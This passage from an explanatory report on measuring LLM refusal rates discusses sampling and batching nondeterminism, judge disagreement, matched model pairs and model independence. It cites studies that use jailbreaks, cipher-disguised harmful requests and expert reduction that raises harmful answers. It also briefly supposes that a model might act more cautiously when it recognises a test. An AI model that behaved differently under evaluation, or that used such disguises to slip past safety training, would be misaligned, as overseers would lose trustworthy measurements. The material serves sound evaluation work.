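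### Why the overall refusal rate barely moves

Xie and colleagues, by contrast, judge the effect of random sampling to be generally negligible. They ran 26 open models three times at temperature 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The overall compliance rate varied little between runs. When they reran six models at temperature 0, Llama 3 8B's compliance rate went from 22% to 23%, and the largest change, for Vicuna 7B, was from 32% to 37%.

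The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Larsen counted the requests whose label changed at all, whereas Xie and colleagues averaged over all 440. If one request goes from refusal to compliance and another goes the other way, two labels have changed but the average is the same.

How well flips cancel depends on the number of requests. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with 20% of the requests in a test and always gives the same label to the rest:

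| | 440 requests | 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Toss-up requests | 88 | 6 |
| Expected flips between two runs | 44 | 3 |
| Typical net change in refusals (one standard deviation) | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Typical change in the refusal rate | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |

A tenth of the labels flip in both tests, but the refusal rate moves almost four times as much in the small one. This is because the number of flips grows in proportion to the number of requests, while the net change in the number of refusals grows only with the square root of the number of requests. SORRY-Bench also reports a rate for each category, and these rates vary like those of small tests. With ten requests and the same share of toss-ups, a category's rate would typically move by 10 points between runs.

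The same statistical model can be used to estimate how much of A's lead over B could come from sampling. If A and B behaved identically and six of the thirty requests were toss-ups, their totals would differ by three or more about one time in seven, but by six only about once in 2,000 tests. If all thirty were toss-ups, a gap of six or more would occur about 16% of the time. Sampling alone could therefore plausibly explain A's 24 against B's 18 only if at least half of the requests are toss-ups for both models. Running each request several times would show whether they are.

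### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Answers at temperature zero can still vary because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses three-digit arithmetic to explain the problem.

A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but their sums also depend on the order of addition.

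A language model adds up thousands of products to obtain a single number, and the serving system determines the order. The system processes requests in batches to use the chip efficiently. A large batch contains enough work to give every processor core complete sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals at the end. Computing the whole sum on one core resembles (1,000 + 4) + 4, while splitting it resembles 1,000 + (4 + 4).

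Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, rather than from the common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The computation that produces a token normally does not depend on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. The batch size, however, depends on how many other people are using the server, which a customer can neither see nor control.

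Two tests on fixed hardware support this account. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), rerunning a model in the same way changed none of 60 outputs, but processing the prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens. Verma ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and the output changed only in the batch of eight, from the 58th token onwards. A different batch size can therefore alter an answer, but does not always.

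A rounding difference does not change the text when one token's score is clearly the highest. But suppose the token that starts a refusal scores 20.01 and the one that starts a compliant answer scores 20.00. If a different batch size lowers the first score by 0.02, the model picks the other token, and the rest of the response follows from that choice. Gaps this small may be rare at any one position, but a long response has hundreds of positions where one could occur.

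Most near-ties are between two harmless ways of continuing. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers.

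The company then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower, and in one test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in the serving software SGLang.

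### How much scores change between runs at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran eight sets of exam-style multiple-choice questions ten times each on five hosted models, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The same model's accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

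Individual answers changed far more between runs than the averages did. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral 8x7B answered 3 of 100 college mathematics questions correctly in all ten runs and another 72 correctly in only some of them. Some of this variation may come from the scoring, because the program that extracted the answers used many fixed rules and could have failed on an unusual format.

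Atil and colleagues could not inspect the hosted systems, and a host can also change a model without notice. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without speed optimisations, it gave the same output every time, which suggests that the variation comes from the serving system rather than the model. They also found that longer outputs varied more, and suggest limiting output length. In a refusal test, a tight token cap would reduce the variation but would also truncate answers.

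More recent reruns show smaller effects. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated a test of 6,596 differently worded school mathematics problems on four models at temperature zero. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy did not shift systematically.

Refusals behave similarly. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests written in disguised characters. When the researchers repeated conditions at temperature zero, 12% to 58% of the responses were identical to the earlier ones, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Their main measure, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests minus the rate on 100 matched harmless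 ones, moved by 1 to 6 points from run to run.

Changes of this size can reorder models with similar scores. Latif and colleagues ran four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) twice on 200 prompts at temperature zero. The checkpoints gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers in one run, and their order was different in the other. Testers have to generate the answers again to detect this, because judging the saved answers a second time varies only the judge.

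### How one batching result shrank under further tests

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked whether batching affects refusals more than other answers. The same model answered each prompt under different batch conditions at temperature zero, and any change of label counted as a flip. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to reveal social bias. Prompts from tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control. If batching disturbs answers at random, it should flip labels in both sets about equally often.

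The first experiment produced 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat experiment, with prompts chosen to be more sensitive, gave higher rates in a similar ratio, 1.68% and 0.42%. At this point the results suggested that batching particularly threatened safety training.

A manual check weakened that claim. Of 63 answers whose labels had apparently flipped, only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. The automatic scorer had mislabelled the other 46, for example by treating a reworded refusal as something else. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, which is close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels, so scoring errors may explain much of the original difference. Refusals are harder for a program to recognise than the letter of a multiple-choice answer.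 However, only one person did the check, so the corrected rate is also uncertain.

The general claim did not hold in an extension to 15 models, with 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped at practically the same rate as capability labels (0.94 times as often). The flip rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training did not predict a model's rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a relationship. Batching changed 159 answers from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so it did not consistently make the models less safe.

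The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Kadadekar recommends using this frequency as an early warning sign. Some correlation is inevitable, because an automatic scorer gives identical text the same label. This extension also used automatic scoring, so its flip rates may be inflated in the same way as those in the first experiment.

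A third experiment varied which other requests were in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 points, and Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of the records that the intended requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 flips that clearly went in one direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. This is the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models, but 31 flips are too few to show which pattern holds more widely.

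In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested whether batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips by rerunning, on one type of chip, 55 answers whose labels had flipped in the first experiment. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 22 labels flipped again. None flipped when vLLM's batch-invariant setting was on, and the text stayed the same word for word. Batch-dependent arithmetic therefore caused those 22 flips. But 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often batching affects ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar selected prompts already known to flip.

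After correction, the first claim is only that batch size can change a few borderline refusals, in some models and on some serving systems. At the corrected rate of 0.16%, it would change at least one label in about 5% of thirty-prompt tests. At 2.39%, the rate for the most fragile of the 15 models, it would do so in about half of them. If Kadadekar had stopped after the first experiment, he would have published the finding that batching flips safety labels more than three times as often as capability labels.

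### Sampling, serving and judging compared

These experiments counted flips differently, so their headline rates are hard to compare. Larsen also reports the average share of runs that agree with the majority label for each request. Subtracting this from 100% gives the average share that disagree, which, unlike a flip rate, does not automatically rise with the number of runs.

| What varied | Source | Labels that differed |
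|---|---|---|
| Seed, at temperature 1 | Larsen | 3.6% to 7.4% of runs, against the majority |
| Seed, at temperature 0 | Larsen | 1.4% to 3.3% of runs, against the majority |
| Nothing intended, at temperature 0 | Zhang and colleagues | 1.0% to 4.3% between runs |
| Batch conditions, checked by hand | Kadadekar | about 0.16% between conditions |
| Nothing: same judge, same text | Larsen | 0.4% of pairs for Llama 3.1, 3.6% for Qwen 2.5 |
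| Judge: two models, same text | Larsen | 10.9% of answers |

Sampling at temperature 1 changes labels about two to five times as often as rerunning the same model at temperature 0. Some of the variation at temperature 0 comes from Larsen's judge rather than the serving system, because the judge ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in all five runs on 154 requests, but the judge still produced mixed labels for 9 of them. The judge's inconsistency may partly explain why Larsen's figures are so much higher than Kadadekar's hand-checked one. Other likely reasons are the third label and the many requests for copyrighted material.

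A judge model's output can also vary at temperature zero, because the judge runs on the same kind of serving system. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judge models among the tools whose users wrongly assume that temperature zero gives repeatable output.

Changing the judge had the largest effect in the table. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 answers from two of Larsen's models and agreed on 89.1% of them. That sounds high, but both judges called most answers refusals. If each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the greatest possible agreement above chance:

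(0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude labelled 2,520 answers as partial or full compliance that Llama had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened for only 203. As a result, the refusal rate for the same answers was 87% with Llama as judge and 80% with Claude. Adding prompts would reduce the effect of random flips but not this difference.

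A judge used for both A and B can still err more often on one than on the other. Larsen's judge contradicted itself about eight times as often on Qwen 2.5's answers as on Llama's. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so disagreement between judges does not explain all the instability. The drop does not show exactly how much of the instability came from the judges, because the models' own answers probably also varied most in the discarded cases.

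### Temperature zero or the deployed temperature

Testers have good reasons for choosing either a higher or a lower temperature. Xie and colleagues used 0.7 because commercial chat services sample their answers by default. They note that another benchmark, TrustLLM, used 1 for its writing tasks, partly to catch rare bad answers, and that an early version of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark used 0.01 to keep answers stable. Its developers listed the low temperature as a limitation, because models may give more unsafe answers at higher temperatures.

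Claims about what users will encounter are better tested at the deployed temperature. A request that the model refuses only 60% of the time at that temperature can look like one it always refuses when tested at temperature zero. The high agreement that Larsen found at temperature zero does not remove this problem, because it shows that one run at temperature zero predicts other such runs, not the behaviour of a product that samples at 0.7 or 1.

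Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared two ways of testing models on about 90 safety prompts. The first imitated a standard benchmark, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The second sampled the same prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores in the first test could have substantially different failure rates in the second. However, Broadwater counted incoherent answers as failures along with harmful ones, and sampling at a high temperature can make text less coherent. A higher failure rate in this test therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of harmful answers.

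Temperature can also shift the average. The shifts in SORRY-Bench were small, but *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports a larger one in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that normally passes text through the same layers several times. With only one pass, its "refusal gap", the paper's main measure of refusal, was 0.133 at temperature 0 but averaged 0.029 over three seeds at temperature 0.7, with one seed slightly negative. The researchers had deliberately impaired this model, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ones.

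Temperature zero is more useful for detecting changes between versions, because one run per version may be enough. The same check at the deployed temperature needs repeated runs. Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, three runs were enough for 97% agreement with the five-run majority at temperature 0.3, but not at 0.7 or 1.

A tester who can run each request only once for A and B has to choose between the deployed temperature and temperature zero. The deployed temperature gives a noisier estimate of the rate that matters, while temperature zero gives a steadier estimate of a rate that may be slightly different.

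### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

Some testers fix the random seed to get repeatable answers at a realistic temperature, but the answers can still change between runs because the seed doesn't fix the token probabilities. To pick a token, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1, which the seed does fix, and checks which token's share of that range contains it. Suppose the token that starts a refusal has a probability of 0.600 and covers the range from 0 to 0.600. If the draw is 0.5995, the model refuses. If a different batch size changes the probability to 0.599, the same draw falls outside the token's range and the model complies.

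The standard sampling routine adds a further problem because, according to LMSYS, it is not reproducible when the server processes requests in batches. LMSYS therefore wrote a replacement that calculates the random element directly from the seed, and combined it with batch-invariant arithmetic. Together, these make the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. A tester who runs an open model can use such software, but a customer of a hosted model usually has to accept whatever the provider runs. Atil and colleagues fixed the seed for all their hosted models and still got different answers at temperature zero, where there are no random draws for a seed to control.

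Even perfect reproducibility would not show whether A refuses more often than B. A fixed seed and deterministic software would give 24 against 18 every time, but that result would still come from one draw per request. Another seed might give 22 against 20. Using the same seed for both models does not make the comparison fairer, because the same random number picks different tokens when the models' probabilities differ.

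Batch-invariant arithmetic has a similar limit. It always rounds the same way, but its rounding is no more correct than any other, and a product that runs without it will sometimes give a different answer. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The tester has to vary the seed to find out how much the result depends on chance. A tester who chooses several seeds in advance and publishes them can still measure the spread between runs, and others can repeat the test as closely as their software allows. Larsen did this with seeds 42 to 46.

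## Comparisons of models: matched pairs and released products

Repeated runs can show that one model refuses more often than another under one set of conditions, but not why. Released models usually differ in too many ways for a tester to attribute the difference to architecture, so a matched pair gives much better evidence about causes.

### What differs between two released models

| Difference | How it could change a refusal rate |
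|---|---|
| Training data | One model has read more text about the harmful subjects in the test |
| Safety training | One developer rewards outright refusals, another rewards partial but safe answers |
| Reasoning mode | One model reasons before it answers, which can also use up a token cap |
| Chat template | The markers around each message differ, and a host may use an outdated version |
| Treatment of the system prompt | One model follows the operator's instructions more closely |
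| Provider filters | A filter blocks some requests before the model answers |
| Numerical precision | The host stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory |
| Silent updates | The provider changes the product between two tests |

Several of these are hard to see from outside. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service. The first is that a provider can change a model without announcing it, and can retire old versions so that nobody can repeat a test. The paper cites a prime number recognition test in which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

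The second is credit assignment, because a tester sees only the combined behaviour of the model, the hidden system prompt, the filters and any other components. Michaelov and colleagues argue that even if versions were stable, a tester could compare closed models only as complete products, without learning why one behaves differently. A tester can still identify the effects of some components. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, counts requests that the provider's system blocks separately from refusals that the model writes.

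Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve the versioning problem and let a tester run the model without the surrounding product. But developers may not disclose how they trained these models. *Refuse without Refusal* gives this as a reason for not basing its main analysis on released chat models. One such model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests, and outsiders cannot trace this to any particular part of its training.

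The main experiments therefore started from base models and gave them all the same additional training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. After this training, Mistral's base model complied with at most 8% of the requests on either of two harmful test sets, whichever kind of safety reply it had learnt from. The released chat model has the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain its 70% compliance rate. The comparison does not show which part of Mistral's own training was responsible. Safety examples also made up a fifth of the experimental training data, which may be a far larger share than in a commercial model's training.

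### OpenAI's matched pair and its production models

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared both a matched pair and two released OpenAI models. They wanted to know whether a new kind of safety training worked better than training a model to refuse. Refusal training teaches the model to judge the request and then either help fully or decline. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead, with the reward

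r = h × s,

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. A safe answer earns more if it offers general information or a useful alternative than if it only declines.

For the matched pair, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training. They were meant to differ only in safety training. The released pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differ in architecture, training data and overall ability.

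All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model graded whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. Human reviewers, who did not see the policy, also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Result for safe-completion training | Matched pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts, automatic grader | Higher | 9 points higher |
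| Safety on malicious prompts, automatic grader | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Answers that reviewers rated safe | 90% against 87% | 90% against 85% |
| Answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe | A third fewer | Half as many |
| How often reviewers found each model's answer more helpful | 53% against 30% | 56% against 32% |

Dual-use prompts are requests that could be legitimate but could also help someone do harm. Models with safe-completion training did better on these prompts in both comparisons, and the matched pair makes it likely that the training caused at least some of the improvement.

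On malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3, but the matched pair showed no comparable gain. GPT-5's other training or greater ability could account for the 10 points, or safe-completion training might work better in a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Someone who had seen only the released models might have credited the whole difference to safe-completion training. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to test a version of GPT-5 with refusal training.

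Comparing the released pair is still useful in practice, because a company choosing between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking needs to know which is safer, whatever the cause of the difference. The matched pair is less useful for that decision because the company would deploy neither of its models.

Safe-completion training also affects what a refusal count means. If A had refusal training and B had safe-completion training, A might decline a borderline request while B gives general safety information without the dangerous details. A judge that treats everything except a refusal as compliance would mark B as less safe, even though neither answer is harmful. Some or all of A's six extra refusals could be cases like this.

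### Dense and mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.5

Mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. In each layer, a small network called the router scores many sub-networks called experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring few, whose outputs are then combined. Qwen3.5-27B is dense, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

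Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tested both models under the same protocol. They mainly studied how to make refusals more supportive, and used the second model to check whether their results depended on the dense architecture. They gave the models 403 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, in their original wording and in 19 altered forms, including ciphers and translations. They also used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look unsafe.

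| Test | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench compliance, original wording | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| SORRY-Bench compliance, average of 19 altered forms | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| SORRY-Bench compliance, Caesar cipher only | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| XSTest unsafe requests refused, no system prompt | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| XSTest unsafe requests refused, long system prompt | 78.5% | 67.0% |
| XSTest safe requests refused, no system prompt | 13.2% | 13.6% |

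Most of the rates are close, but the mixture-of-experts model complied 8.2 points more often when the request was in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With 403 requests, that gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance even though the cipher was one of 19 altered forms.

The XSTest gap under the long system prompt is about 2.6 standard errors, which is weaker evidence given the number of comparisons in the study. The prompt told the models how to respond to people in crisis and other sensitive messages. If the gap is real, it is an interaction between prompt and model, because the same prompt raised refusals by 19.5 points in one model and 7.5 in the other. A tester who used only this prompt could have concluded that dense models are safer, even though there was no difference without a system prompt.

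Neither result isolates the effect of architecture. The models share a developer, Alibaba, but differ in total size and in the number of parameters they use per token. Alibaba could also have trained them on different amounts of data or adjusted their safety training separately. The similar scores do not prove that architecture has no effect, since two differences could have cancelled out.

The same study provides clearer evidence about training. Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 7,019 examples of supportive refusals. Compliance with the original SORRY-Bench requests fell to 0.0% in both. On XSTest without a system prompt, refusals of unsafe requests also fell, to 17.0% in the dense model and 19.0% in the other, probably because the examples covered only five kinds of risk. Training changed both models' scores on these two tests by 17 to 42 points, whereas the models had differed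 by less than one point beforehand.

### A closer match between architectures

To test the effect of architecture, a developer can train a new model on an existing model's recipe. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Olmo Hybrid* with Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 is a transformer, whose attention layers let each token draw directly on earlier ones. The new model replaces three quarters of these layers with recurrent ones, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

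Even this pair is not perfectly matched. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Merrill and colleagues also changed some training settings and used a different method to adapt the released hybrid to long texts. On a test with 64,000-token texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With Olmo 3's long-text method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the change of method accounts for 8.1 of the 14.1 points. The remaining 6.0 points are better evidence of the architecture's effect, although the smaller differences in training may have contributed.

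These results concern ability, not refusal. Merrill and colleagues also applied Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid, so comparing refusals between the two finished models would test the effect of architecture much better than comparing A with B.

### The same model with fewer active experts

Comparing a model with itself after changing one setting gives an even closer match. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) did this with nine mixture-of-experts models. Operators can make these models faster by sending each token to fewer experts. In six models that the researchers timed, using about two thirds of the usual number of experts made text generation 15 to 28% faster when the server handled eight requests at once.

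Each model answered 472 harmful requests with its usual number of experts and again with fewer. The table gives the results for seven models under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

| Model | Harmful answers, usual experts | Change with about two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite | 41.7% | +0.8 |
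| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The first three increases are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rerunning the unchanged models with the prompts in a different order produced a net change of at most 2.75 points. Human annotators confirmed the largest effect, but put it at 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in refusals.

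Most of the change arose at the start of the response. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. When the researchers used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that, the changes in the three affected models shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points.

Because the weights stayed the same, this is strong evidence that using fewer experts changes refusals in some models. It is not evidence that mixture-of-experts models refuse less than dense ones, because the effect differed in size and even direction between mixture-of-experts models, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change with plainly worded requests.

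In the experiment, the same setting also widened the gap between two models. With their usual experts, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers 3.0 points more often than DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With about two thirds of the experts in both, the difference was 14.8 points. A customer who compares two open models through an outside host may not know whether the host has made this change.

A host might also choose the model's numerical precision. Under the jailbreak, the developer's 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE had a rate of harmful answers 8.5 points lower than the original's, although it was less accurate. A compressed copy can therefore look safer than the original.

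### How many models a claim about architecture needs

Suppose A is a mixture-of-experts model and B is dense. Testing them on 3,000 requests instead of 30 would measure these two models much more precisely, but it would still compare only one model of each architecture. For a general claim about architectures, the sample size is the number of independently trained models.

A simple calculation shows how few models are too few. Take n independent models of each architecture whose training does not differ systematically. If architecture has no effect, any division of the 2n models into two groups of n is equally likely. Even if every model of one architecture refuses more than every model of the other, the two-sided p-value is

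2 / C(2n, n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n models from 2n.

| Models per architecture | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |

Without further assumptions, a tester therefore needs at least four independent models of each architecture to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, no matter how many prompts each model answers. Claims about types of safety training have the same problem. In Kadadekar's batching study, even 15 models were too few to rule out a link between training type and flip rate.

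Models can differ by chance even when their developers do everything the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 models with one billion parameters and the same architecture. The models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each pretrained model then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time.

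The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. Differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data's share. But they suggest that chance in training could matter about as much as the choice of data, at least in small models.

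Chang and colleagues also compared which prompts each model failed to refuse. They calculated the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates on each prompt, corrected for sampling noise:

| The two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

In 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models. This fell to 27% for pairs trained on the same data in different pretraining runs. A tester who picks the prompts that best expose one model's weaknesses may therefore make a near-identical model look safer.

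Other experiments measured this chance variation in points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning five times with different seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two seeds and found differences of up to 8 points in refusals of harmless requests, but at most 2.3 points in the rate of harmful answers. A matched pair with one model per condition can therefore show a gap of several points by chance. The three-point difference in OpenAI's human safety ratings could be such a gap, and testing more prompts would not rule this out because it would not show how much the result varies between training runs.

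Models with different names may not be independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and found that developers had trained only six from scratch, while the others were fine-tuned versions of those six. Models from different developers can also be related. The same tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

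Separately pretrained models from one developer may still share safety data and policies. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), Giskard's safety benchmark, every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%. A comparison of five models from each company would mostly reflect the two companies' approaches to safety, so the ten models would not be ten independent observations.

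Studies of wrong answers disagree on how much belonging to the same family matters:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among 349 models, those with the same developer or architecture were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) found more similar errors within families of vision-language models, with an average correlation of 0.67 against 0.53 across families. By its estimate, 17 models carried as much information as fewer than three independent ones.
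- *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after controlling for ability.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models, but no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

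All four concern questions with right answers, where a hard question can cause errors in models from every family. They suggest that choosing models from different families is not enough to make the models independent, but they do not show how strongly refusals are correlated.

### When a less capable model looks safer

A model may fail to comply with a harmful request because it does not understand the request. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones. Giskard thinks this is probably an artefact, because small models may be unable to follow a complicated role play or decode a disguised request. Less capable models did better against encoded requests in particular, which fits this explanation, but Giskard did not test the explanation directly.

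Suppose a model complies only with requests it can decode. Its compliance rate is then d × c, where d is the share of requests it decodes and c is the share of decoded requests that it answers. A weak model with d = 0.1 and c = 0.5 complies with 5% of the requests. A strong model with d = 0.9 and c = 0.15 complies with 13.5%. The weak model looks safer, although it answers more than three times as large a share of the requests it decodes.

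The Caesar cipher result for the two Qwen3.5 models may have the same cause. Barmina and colleagues interpret the dense model's low compliance on ciphers as a sign that it often failed to decode the request. The mixture-of-experts model may simply have decoded more requests. Asking both models to decode harmless sentences in the same cipher would help check this.

Ability is also hard to separate from reasoning mode. Giskard found that reasoning models were better at resisting harmful requests disguised as academic exercises or mathematical proofs. It cautioned that developers had also changed their training data and methods between generations, so the improvement may not come from reasoning alone.

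Recognising a test could also affect the two models unequally. A model that notices an artificial scenario might behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Suppose A and B would both refuse 60% of harmful requests in ordinary use. If A recognises half of the test prompts and refuses all of those, while B recognises none, A refuses 80% of the test and B refuses 60%, so test recognition accounts for the whole gap. Replacing obviously artificial prompts with realistic ones and checking whether the gap shrinks would give some evidence of whether this is happening.

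### Identical settings or recommended settings

The same temperature setting can affect two models differently, so matching it may not make a comparison fair. In *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, Helzner (2026) asked GPT-4o to prioritise insurance claims and estimated how consistently it chose the option that his statistical model ranked highest. Consistency fell as the temperature rose, with an estimated slope of −31 and a 90% interval from −66 to −8.

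The same task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a slope of −3.6, with an interval from −54 to 39. Helzner did not reproduce the effect, but temperature may still affect Claude, because the interval is wide enough to include GPT-4o's slope and the estimated probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper was only 82%. Helzner could also test only a smaller range of temperatures on Claude, because Anthropic's service allowed a maximum of 1 and OpenAI's a maximum of 2.

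Such a difference is plausible even if both providers use the same formula for temperature. In the earlier example, halving the temperature raised a model's probability of refusing from 60% to 69%. If another model's probability starts at 98%, the same change raises it to almost 100%, a gain of about 2 percentage points instead of 9.

Identical settings are still better for studying how two open models respond to a particular condition. They ensure that a difference between the models isn't caused by the tester giving one a stricter system prompt. But the tester has to choose the common setting, and that choice may suit one model better.

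Recommended settings are better for comparing products as their makers intend people to use them. But if only model A's maker recommends a system prompt about safety, model A may refuse more requests because of the prompt. That is an advantage for a customer who will use the prompt, but it is not evidence that training made model A safer. A customer who plans to use a different system prompt should test both models with that prompt.

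If the budget allows, the tester can run the same requests under identical settings and again under each maker's recommended settings to see whether the choice matters. If A leads by about 20 points under both, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the lead. If A leads only under recommended settings, the tester can give B the system prompt recommended for A and see whether B's refusals rise to match A's.

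## Studies that vary several test conditions at once

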